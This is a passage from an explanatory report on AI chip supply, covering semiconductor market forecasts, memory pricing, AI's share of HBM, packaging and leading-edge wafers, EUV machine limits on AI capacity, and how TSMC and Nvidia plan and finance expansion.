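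where r is the logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips. T is how long the specialised chip must stay in use to cost the same as a series of ordinary ones, and it gets longer when the design cost is spread over fewer chips. With the $30 million design and a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip, the model gives these minimum volumes:

| Speed-up from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year (2000–04) | General chips improve 8% a year (2008–13) |
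|---|---|---|
| 100x | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10x | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2x | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Slower progress in ordinary processors made specialised chips much more attractive. But the volumes in the last column are too low, because in the model a chip can stay in use for as long as it takes to pay off. For a volume of 27,000 chips, that is 46 years, longer than any data centre would keep a chip.

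Companies that want to compete with Nvidia now have to beat GPUs rather than ordinary processors. The compute a dollar buys in AI chips has been growing by 40 to 50% a year, about as fast as ordinary processors improved in 2000–04. A start-up whose chip is twice as fast as today's GPU could lose that lead in under two years.

Software adds to the fixed cost. Rewriting a program the size of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million at Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 per line. Neural networks are much easier to move to a new chip. Google's six TPU applications had 100 to 1,500 lines of model code each, though the software underneath took far more work. Patel thinks AI coding tools are now making that work cheaper.

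### Could the hardware hold back better algorithms?

Chips influence which ideas succeed. Researchers had studied neural networks since the 1950s but largely lost interest after the mid-1990s, when computers were too slow for them. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet ran on GPUs, which had been developed for video games, and cut the best error rate in an image-recognition contest from 25.8% to 16.4%. Thompson and Spanuth expect specialisation to divide computing into a "fast lane" for applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" for the rest.

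Methods that can't use a chip's matrix units are now at a very large speed disadvantage. Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit matrix operations per second but only 130 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones. A method that needed 32-bit arithmetic and couldn't use the matrix units would have to use about 135 times fewer operations to match the speed of one that used them at 8 bits. Researchers might reject such a method because it runs slowly on existing chips, and chip designers would then have no reason to support it.

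Designers can also misjudge what users need. At a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators covered the type of network commonly used for images. That type made up only about 5% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres.

This risk doesn't rule out new algorithms. Dally describes a hybrid language model from Nvidia that replaces part of the Transformer with a method whose computing needs grow more slowly as the text gets longer. But developers will find it much easier to adopt ideas like this one, which still do most of their computation as matrix multiplications, than ideas that need a different kind of chip.

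## How large is the chip market, and how much of it can AI still take?

Chip sales will reach about $1.80 trillion in 2026, 127% more than in 2025, and about $2.60 trillion in 2027, according to the December 2026 forecast by World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), reported in EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). WSTS is a non-profit organisation of chip companies that collects their monthly sales. Its figures cover all semiconductors, from AI accelerators to simple sensors. Most of the growth in 2026 comes from higher memory prices, so the number of chips sold has grown far less than revenue.

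WSTS has raised its forecast several times. A year earlier it expected 2026 sales of $975 billion, according to DQ India's *Global semiconductor market approaches $1 trillion in 2026*. In June it forecast more than $1.5 trillion in *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Sales in the first half of the year reached $702 billion, twice as much as a year before, and WSTS recalculated its June forecast with the actual results in *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026).

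| WSTS forecast | Sales in 2026 | Sales in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $975 billion | – |
| June 2026 | $1,511 billion | $1,914 billion |
| June forecast with actual second-quarter sales | $1,655 billion | About $2,100 billion |
| December 2026 | $1,803 billion | $2,599 billion |

The 2026 figure should be close to the final total, because WSTS already has actual sales for three quarters of the year. The 2027 figure is much less certain. WSTS raised it by 36% in six months, and it could easily be wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars in either direction.

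### How much of the growth is just higher prices?

Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) breaks down the December forecast by chip type. WSTS counts AI accelerators as logic. The table shows sales in billions of dollars, with the two rows for chips other than memory calculated by subtraction.

| Type of chip | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
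|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230 | 1,023 | 1,535 | 345% | 50% |
| Logic | 300 | 465 | 691 | 55% | 49% |
| Everything else | 266 | 315 | 373 | 19% | 18% |
| All chips except memory | 566 | 780 | 1,064 | 38% | 36% |
| All chips | 796 | 1,803 | 2,599 | 127% | 44% |

Memory accounts for 79% of the increase in 2026. Without memory, the market grows 38%. In August, the market research firm Gartner expected only 22%, but WSTS's own June forecast implied 25%, so the gap is probably due mostly to strong sales later in the year.

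WSTS says that both AI demand and higher prices raised memory sales, but it doesn't forecast how many chips companies will sell. An April forecast by Gartner (2026) allows a rough split between price and volume. Gartner expected prices to rise 125% for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and 234% for NAND flash, which stores files. It expected total memory revenue to rise 2.9-fold, from $216 billion to $633 billion. If all memory prices rose by only the DRAM percentage, to 2.25 times their earlier level, the amount of memory sold would grow 30%. Since Gartner expected NAND prices to rise more than that, its forecast implies smaller growth in volume. Higher prices therefore account for at least three quarters of the expected growth in memory revenue, measured on a logarithmic scale.

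Gartner has since raised its forecast for 2026 memory revenue to $837 billion, partly because prices rose more than it expected, according to IT-Online (2026). The details of the April split are out of date, but price is very likely still the main cause.

If the amount of memory sold grows 30% in 2026, total chip sales at 2025 memory prices would be about $1.08 trillion, an increase of 36% instead of 127%. The rest of the increase would come from higher memory prices, which give AI companies no extra computing power. Even 36% may overstate the growth in physical output, because other chips have become more expensive too.

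### What expensive memory does to phones and PCs

AI affects the price of phone memory because HBM is made of DRAM dies, so memory makers can use the same wafer capacity for HBM or ordinary DRAM. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the next generation. HBM is taking most of the new DRAM capacity, leaving little of it for other products. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each CPU in Nvidia's Rubin racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation.

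Phone and PC makers have to pay the higher price and will pass at least some of it on to customers. In early 2026, phone companies still expected sales to grow by a few percent and were ordering chips accordingly. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by a little over 10%, and assumed a 10 to 15% fall for consumer devices as a whole. Evertiq's *Gartner* (2026) reports that Gartner expects high memory prices to "destroy, or at least delay, non-AI demand into 2028" and doesn't expect much relief on prices until late 2027.

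Lower phone and PC sales free up memory for AI, but not much. A 10% cut in consumer shipments would release about 3% of the world's DRAM supply, and a 25% cut about 7%. That 7% equals nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in gigabytes, but HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so switching that capacity to HBM would meet only about a quarter of the demand.

Memory makers also now have less reason to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable, but DRAM prices have risen so much that margins on ordinary DRAM now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. AI chip companies would probably have to pay more for HBM to get a larger share of the wafers.

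### Taking capacity or building it

The number of chips available for AI is the industry's total output multiplied by AI's share of it. AI companies can therefore get more chips by taking a larger share or by paying the industry to expand.

Taking a larger share is faster because the factories already exist. If Apple or Qualcomm gives up some wafers at TSMC, Nvidia can use the same production lines. Nvidia can also afford to pay more for the wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers spent about $7 billion on logic wafers in 2025, while buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips. Doubling the price of those wafers would have added less than 4% to the price of the chips. A phone maker would have much more trouble absorbing the same increase in wafer prices.

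This source of growth ends when AI has all the capacity, or all that other buyers are willing to give up. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the industry, which has to build and equip new factories. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment makers, expects equipment sales to grow 23% to $166 billion in 2026 and to reach $229 billion in 2028, which works out to about 17% a year after 2026. These sales measure additions and replacements rather than total capacity, but they give an idea of how gradual the expansion is.

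AI data centres account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, according to Gartner (2026), which expects more than 53% by 2030. Even if AI took the whole market, its share would grow only 2.7-fold. Gartner's forecast implies that the share grows about 10% a year. At that rate, AI chip revenue can't keep doubling unless the whole market grows enormously. But revenue is a poor guide to physical capacity, because an AI chip sells for far more than the silicon in it costs to make. The share of each component that AI uses is a better guide.

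### AI's share of each component

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's HBM, CoWoS packaging and leading-edge logic went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It starts with the number of chips each company sold and works back from the sale dates to when TSMC and the memory makers did the manufacturing. It then adds unsold chips, including 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which US export rules stopped it from selling to China in April 2025.

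Epoch AI then works out how many logic wafers these chips needed, allowing for faulty dies and failed packages as in the earlier H100 example. It does similar calculations for CoWoS wafers and for HBM, which it measures in dollars.

Finally, Epoch AI divides by world supply. To estimate the number of wafers, it divides the revenue TSMC reports for each node by an estimated wafer price. For example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar 385,000 for TSMC. For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses analysts' reports of capacity, and for HBM it uses Micron's figure of $35 billion for the size of the market. It repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs to get a range.

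Epoch AI has published two versions of the 2025 results. The last column shows how much AI production could grow if the four companies took all the supply that others used.

| Component | Share in the headline result | Share in the detailed methodology | Possible growth from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | 90% | 1.1x |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | 87% | 1.1x |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 12% | 10% | 8x to 10x |

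Both logic figures imply around 400,000 AI wafers. They differ mainly because the headline figure uses supply from an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer wafers.

The four companies were using nearly all the HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, so they could use much more only if supply grew. Their share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, partly because newer chips need more memory and partly because US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. HBM supply can still grow, because its makers can convert ordinary DRAM capacity. The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand in gigabytes in 2026. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, it would use a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers.

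Phones and PCs used most of the leading-edge logic wafers, so AI chip designers could take a lot of capacity from them even though the production lines were already busy.

The 12% is an underestimate of AI's total use because Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several others, as well as the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data centres need. The unassigned part of supply includes any errors in the estimates, so it isn't all spare capacity or phone chips. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones, and several outside estimates for CoWoS and HBM agree with them fairly well.

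### When would AI use all the leading-edge wafers?

If AI's wafer use grows faster than supply, the time until AI uses everything is

years = ln(1/s) / ln(a/b)

where s is AI's share today, a is the yearly growth factor of AI's wafer use and b is the growth factor of supply. Suppose AI starts with 12%, doubles its use every year, and supply grows 20% a year. Then ln(1/0.12) / ln(2/1.2) is about 4.2 years. The table sets total supply in 2025 to 100.

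| Year | Wafers AI would use | Total supply | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| 2026 | 24 | 120 | 20% |
| 2027 | 48 | 144 | 33% |
| 2028 | 96 | 173 | 56% |
| 2029 | 192 | 207 | 93% |
| 2030 | 384 | 249 | 154%, which is impossible |

AI's share of wafers seems small for years, and then the remaining supply runs out quickly. In 2028, AI would be using only a little over half of the wafers, but its growth would have to slow in less than two years.

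A doubling of AI's wafer use is a reasonable assumption. The four designers' spending on logic wafers rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7.0 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assumes constant wafer prices, which implies that the number of wafers also grew about 2.3-fold.

The assumption about supply is less certain. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world made about 2.5 million wafers at 3 and 5 nm in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. If supply kept growing at that rate, AI would need about eight years to take all of it. But growth was slowing by the end of 2025, when quarterly output was 30% higher than a year earlier. At 30% a year, AI would take all of the supply in 4.9 years. Some of the measured growth may also come from higher wafer prices, which Epoch AI's method would count as extra wafers.

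Other changes make less difference. If AI starts at 10% instead of 12%, it reaches its limit in 4.5 years. If other products keep a fifth of the wafers because their buyers are willing to pay for them, it takes 3.7 years.

AI computing power would still grow after that point, but more slowly. AI compute sold grew 3.1x in 2025 while wafer use grew about 2.3x, so each wafer provided roughly 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. If that improvement continued, AI compute would grow 2.8x a year if wafer use doubled annually, and about 1.7x if wafer use grew only 20%.

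### Why the 3 nm share is already much higher

AI's share of wafers differs a lot between the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes, which an average over both doesn't show. In 2025, most AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, used the 5 nm family, while phones and PCs used most of the 3 nm wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers together, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the main AI chips are moving to 3 nm in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the processors and network chips in Rubin's racks. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The 2027 figure comes from their own model, and both figures include the processors and network chips that Epoch AI leaves out, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12%.

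If AI's share starts at 60%, its use doubles each year and supply grows 20% a year, the formula gives about one year. TSMC has been expanding faster than 20% a year. Its 3 nm capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to a press report cited by TrendForce (2026), another market research firm. Demand still exceeds supply, and Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their rated capacity in the second half of the year.

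Phones are the largest remaining source of 3 nm wafers for AI, using about 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that giving a quarter of these to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. At about 8.8 H100e each, the Rubins would add around 6.2 million H100e, roughly 40% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026. The extra GPUs would also need memory and packaging, which might not be available.

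AI chip production will keep growing after it takes up all 3 nm capacity. Some of the phone chips leaving 3 nm are making a planned move to 2 nm, and AI chips can move there later. AI companies can also keep buying 5 nm wafers. AI's share of 3 nm therefore overstates how close AI is to the limit, and the 12% figure understates it.

A rough estimate for 2026 falls between the two. If TSMC's 3 nm capacity averages 160,000 wafers a month, AI gets about 1.1 million of the year's 1.9 million. If the world also makes 2.4 million 5 nm wafers, as it did in 2025, AI's 3 nm wafers alone are about a quarter of the combined total. AI's real share must be higher, because Nvidia still makes many Blackwells at 5 nm, although new 2 nm production adds to the supply. If AI starts at a quarter in 2026, its use doubles every year and supply grows 20% a year, it would exhaust the leading-edge wafers in 2029.

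## What limits the number of AI chips that can be made?

An AI chip consists of a processor die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them. The scarcest of these limits how many chips the industry can finish, and in 2026 all three are scarce. TSMC can add packaging capacity fairly quickly, but memory and leading-edge wafers will probably stay scarce until new factories open in 2027 and 2028. After that, the limit could be the number of EUV lithography machines that ASML can build.

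| Scarce item | Time needed to expand | Partial substitutes | When it limits AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Under two years | Intel's EMIB, other packaging firms | Now |
| HBM | About two years for a new factory | Ordinary DRAM | Now until late 2027 or 2028 |
| Leading-edge wafers | Two to three years for a new factory | Converted 5 nm lines, older nodes | Now until 2028 |
| EUV machines | Over a year, as 2027 is nearly sold out | Faster machines, multiple patterning | 2027 or later |

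### Packaging

TrendForce projected that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would grow by 60 to 73%, from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to between 120,000 and 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company expands CoWoS a lot every year but still struggles to meet demand, as NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026) reports.

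The number of finished chips may grow more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers because packages are getting larger. The biggest package TSMC plans for 2028 takes up about 2.5 times as much of a wafer as today's biggest. It also holds more processor dies and memory, so fewer packages wouldn't necessarily mean less computing power.

Packaging lines are simpler than chip factories and quicker to build. Jensen Huang said in early 2025 that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years. TSMC also has competitors in packaging, such as Intel, whose EMIB technology connects dies through small pieces of silicon set into the base of the package instead of a large interposer under all of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia has signed agreements with the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and with several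 makers of substrates, the boards that packages sit on. TSMC plans to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, according to Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). With so many ways to expand, packaging is unlikely to limit chip production in 2030.

### High-bandwidth memory

Micron has suggested that it can meet only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers, according to Tom's Hardware. AI chips already use about 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers could produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, but that is also in short supply.

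The memory shortage began when memory makers cut back on building factories. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the March 2026 podcast *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that they were losing money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for three or four years. He argues that reasoning models made higher memory demand predictable in 2024, but that prices took about a year to reflect this and companies took another three to six months to start building. A factory takes two years to build, so he expects no meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

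In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to increase output at their existing sites. ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to grow by about 75% in 2026. Memory output won't grow as fast, because newer types of DRAM need more lithography steps per wafer, as ASML's managers explained on a call summarised in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

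Chip designers could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and get three to four times as many gigabytes from each memory wafer, but the memory would have much less bandwidth. A stack of HBM4 sends 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second, or about 2.6 terabytes per second. By Patel's figures, ordinary DDR5 memory connected along the same length of chip edge would transfer 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less. The chip's arithmetic units would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly.

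That might be acceptable for AI agents that work in the background for hours, but Patel doubts that many customers would want it. He thinks Anthropic could already offer its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, and he takes the fact that it doesn't as a sign that buyers prefer speed. This is fairly weak evidence, since a company short of chips may prefer to sell its most profitable service.

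Memory makers also hope to stack memory cells vertically within a single die, a design called 3D DRAM, which would produce far more bits from each EUV exposure. Patel expects it around the end of this decade or early in the next, and factories would first need a lot of new equipment.

### Leading-edge wafers and cleanrooms

TSMC's 3 nm lines could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the spring of 2026, and more than half of those wafers went to AI. Patel says the biggest obstacle to making more in 2026 and 2027 is a lack of cleanrooms, the halls where chips are made. Filters have to replace all the air in a cleanroom about every three seconds, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. A factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months.

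TSMC's next 3 nm factories should start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and at another Tainan site in 2028, according to NOWnews. They will reach full output later. The company also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

Until then, TSMC has to get more from its existing factories. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was moving 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production and working to increase wafer output at every site. Moving the equipment adds capacity for Rubin and Google's newer TPUs but leaves less 5 nm capacity for Blackwell.

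A new competitor would need even longer. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach high volume. Elon Musk wants to build a Texas factory called Terafab that would make a million wafers a month. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.48 million wafers across all its nodes in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.5 million a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two but couldn't develop a competitive process quickly. TSMC has confirmed that it is discussing the project, on the condition that it would run any joint factory itself.

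### EUV machines

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. It plans to increase this capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, according to its *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026). These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

By July 2026, customers had booked nearly all EUV capacity through 2027 (Euronext, 2026). In October, ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

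TSMC seems less worried. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it arranges capacity with equipment suppliers well in advance. Both companies could be right if TSMC has reserved the machines it needs and other customers have to wait. TSMC may also have planned its expansion around the number of machines it knew it could get.

ASML can't expand much faster because each machine depends on parts that few people know how to make. A laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times, until the tin is hot enough to give off extreme ultraviolet light. Curved mirrors, about 18 per machine according to Patel, then direct the light onto the mask and the wafer. Even a tiny flaw in one mirror can spoil the image. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at up to nine times gravity, and each new layer must line up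 with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

The German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand of its staff do this work. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and retests it, which takes many months. ASML says it can make its planned increases without building new cleanrooms, so suppliers like Zeiss probably limit production more than its own factory space does.

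### Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling

Patel used the supply of EUV machines to estimate the most AI capacity the world could add in 2030. He started from what it takes to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems, measured as IT power. They need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumed that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

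passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

He rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. The world had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the time, and he expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, which would use about a quarter of that capacity.

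The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing capacity they support costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore afford to pay ASML far more, but money alone wouldn't get them many more machines in the next few years.

The wafer requirement looks plausible. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm would make 700,000 Rubin GPUs, so 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000. A gigawatt would supply each of those GPUs with 2.8 kilowatts, compared with 2.1 kilowatts for the older GB200. However, Chiam and colleagues also work for SemiAnalysis, so their figures don't independently confirm the requirement.

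The speed of 75 wafers an hour is more surprising. ASML rates its current model at 230, and at that speed the ceiling would be about 600 gigawatts. But rated speeds assume favourable conditions, and many installed machines are older and slower. A rough check also supports Patel, because chipmakers wouldn't be so short of machines if the machines ran close to their rated speed. At 230 wafers an hour, about 275 machines could do 500 million passes a year. TSMC's 3 nm wafers and the world's 5 nm wafers come to about 4.3 million a year, which would take at most 86 million passes at 20 each. Patel's figures imply about five passes for each DRAM wafer, so memory makers would have to process around 80 million wafers a year to use up the remaining passes, more than four times TSMC's entire output. At 75 wafers an hour, memory makers would need to process only about 15 million, which is much more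 believable.

The weakest assumption is that every EUV machine makes AI chips. Patel himself says this won't happen, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. He estimates that 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI capacity will be added in 2026. If all of it used Rubin chips, it would require 70 to 105 machines, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of those installed. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

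| Assumption | New AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 GW |
| AI gets half of the machines | 100 GW |
| AI gets three-quarters of the machines | 150 GW |
| Machines delivered during 2030 arrive too late to help | About 170 GW |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | About 215 GW |
| The average machine is 13% faster | About 225 GW |

Patel thought ASML would make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even if it expanded aggressively. ASML now hopes to reach that rate in 2028. If it makes 110 a year from then on, machines get 13% faster, and AI uses half to three-quarters of them, the limit is about 120 to 180 gigawatts. The limit falls to about 105 to 155 gigawatts if the machines delivered in 2030 arrive too late to help. So a realistic limit is probably somewhat lower than 200 gigawatts, even though ASML is expanding faster than Patel expected.

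Chipmakers would also need factories to house the machines. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubins would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, or about 920,000 a month, which is more than five times TSMC's 3 nm capacity in early 2026. If the extra wafers came from factories as large and expensive as the 2 nm factory in Bajarin's estimate, the industry would need about 15 of them, which would cost $420 to $450 billion in total. It would need new memory factories as well. So even in 2030, a lack of factories could limit AI chip production before a lack of EUV machines does.

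Gigawatts are also a poor measure of this ceiling. Patel says AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre of die, and that doubling this might make them 20% faster. Chips from the same number of wafers would then use twice as many gigawatts but do only 20% more computing. The number of EUV machines limits how many wafers chipmakers can process, and the computing power from each wafer depends on the chip.

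### Getting by with fewer EUV machines

Chipmakers can speed up their existing machines with upgrades from ASML, which need no new cleanroom and take effect sooner than a new machine would. ASML also plans to introduce a model in early 2027 rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. Patel ignored these improvements to keep his estimate simple. ASML's "High-NA" EUV machines print finer patterns. Intel and Samsung plan to use them in mass production from 2028, and TSMC by 2030 or 2031.

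Chipmakers can also use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light with a longer wavelength, so they can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. With multiple patterning, a chipmaker splits a dense pattern into sparser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Chinese companies make 7 nm chips this way because they can't buy EUV machines. According to ASML's *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026), the company expected to ship about 130 of its most advanced type of DUV machine in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines. But each extra exposure adds more coating, etching and cleaning, and another chance to misalign the pattern, so wafers take longer to make and yields tend to fall.

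Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips at 7 nm again and wondered whether this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while Dylan Patel puts Blackwell at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion, about three to six times as many. Some of that improvement came from better design, which engineers could reuse at 7 nm.

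Dylan Patel replied that comparing arithmetic speeds understates the difference, because large models also lose time moving data between chips. In his example, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper when serving certain Chinese models at 100 tokens a second. But he says the two generations use the same process node, so the gain must have come from design, memory and networking. This partly weakens his argument because, as he accepts, a new 7 nm chip could have some of those improvements too.

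Lower density is a better argument against 7 nm. By TSMC's figures, its 3 nm logic is about three times as dense as its 7 nm logic, so an equivalent 7 nm chip would need about three times the wafer area and more power. It would still need HBM. Patel estimates that memory accounts for 40 to 45% of the EUV passes, so moving all the logic to DUV would cut the EUV machines needed per gigawatt by a little over half. He thinks companies might do this if they were desperate enough for computing power, but considers it unlikely.

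### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

A chip factory costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is full. Take a 2 nm factory that costs $28 billion to build and equip and can process 50,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years, that is $5.6 billion a year, however many wafers the factory sells. Suppose that materials, power and labour add $5,000 per wafer, an illustrative figure. The table shows the yearly profit at the reported 2 nm price of $30,000 per wafer, and at $20,000.

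| Share of capacity in use | Factory cost per wafer | Profit at $30,000 | Profit at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9,300 | $9.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 80% | $11,700 | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 60% | $15,600 | $3.4 billion | –$0.2 billion |
| 40% | $23,300 | $0.4 billion | –$2.0 billion |

A glut usually lowers both prices and factory use, because companies with empty factories cut prices to fill them, as happened to memory makers in 2023. Customers also make shortages look worse than they are by placing the same order with several suppliers and canceling the extras later. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that chip managers' real visibility into demand is "precisely zero".

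Patel describes the opposite problem, in which each company in the chain builds a bit less than its customer asks for. If four companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer asks for, the last one builds enough for only 66% of the original demand.

The example also suggests that fear of losses doesn't fully explain TSMC's caution. At $30,000 a wafer, the factory makes money even when it is 40% full. If only the best and worst outcomes in the table were possible, building it would be profitable on average unless the worst was more than 80% likely. Real factories are less profitable, because the example leaves out research costs and the two or three years before the first wafer. New factories also lower the price of wafers from old ones, and a slump would hit all of them at once. TSMC can sell everything it makes at a gross margin of about 66%, so it has less reason to take the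 risk than its customers would like.

TSMC is still expanding very quickly by its own standards. It will spend $60 to $64 billion on capital investment in 2026, compared with about $100 billion in the previous three years combined. About 70 to 80% of the money is for advanced processes, and 10 to 20% is for packaging, testing, masks and other items. The company is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026). Thirteen of the factories are in Taiwan. TSMC has also added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona to pay for "four or more" factories, which works out to at most $25 billion each.

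In October, TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged. Wei said the company was being "prudent" in planning for 2027 (Exame, 2026). His caution was about expensive components and weak demand for consumer products, and he said AI demand was still far above supply. TSMC expects to invest more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. For 2027 alone, Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion of investment and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

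### How Nvidia takes on some of the risk

A customer can make expansion safer for the chipmaker by promising to buy the output. In the example above, suppose Nvidia agreed to buy 60% of the factory's wafers at $30,000 each for five years, with no right to cancel. The factory would then earn at least $3.4 billion a year, even if nobody else bought any wafers. Nvidia would owe $10.8 billion a year whether or not it could sell the chips. If Nvidia paid for the first year in advance, that money would cover 39% of the construction cost and protect the chipmaker if Nvidia later ran short of money.

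Nvidia had made $390 billion of supply commitments by the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the latest increase came from multiyear memory deals. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company might give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to speed up their expansion.

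| When Nvidia expects to pay | Commitments |
|---|---|
| November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| Later | $26 billion |

Most of this money can't pay for new factories. A factory begun at the end of 2026 would open in late 2028 or 2029, but 70% of the commitments fall due by January 2028. They mainly reserve output from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. Part of the increase may come from higher memory prices, which don't add any chips. The deals still help suppliers justify expansion. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says chipmakers are building faster because long-term commitments from customers have convinced them that demand will exceed supply through at least 2028.

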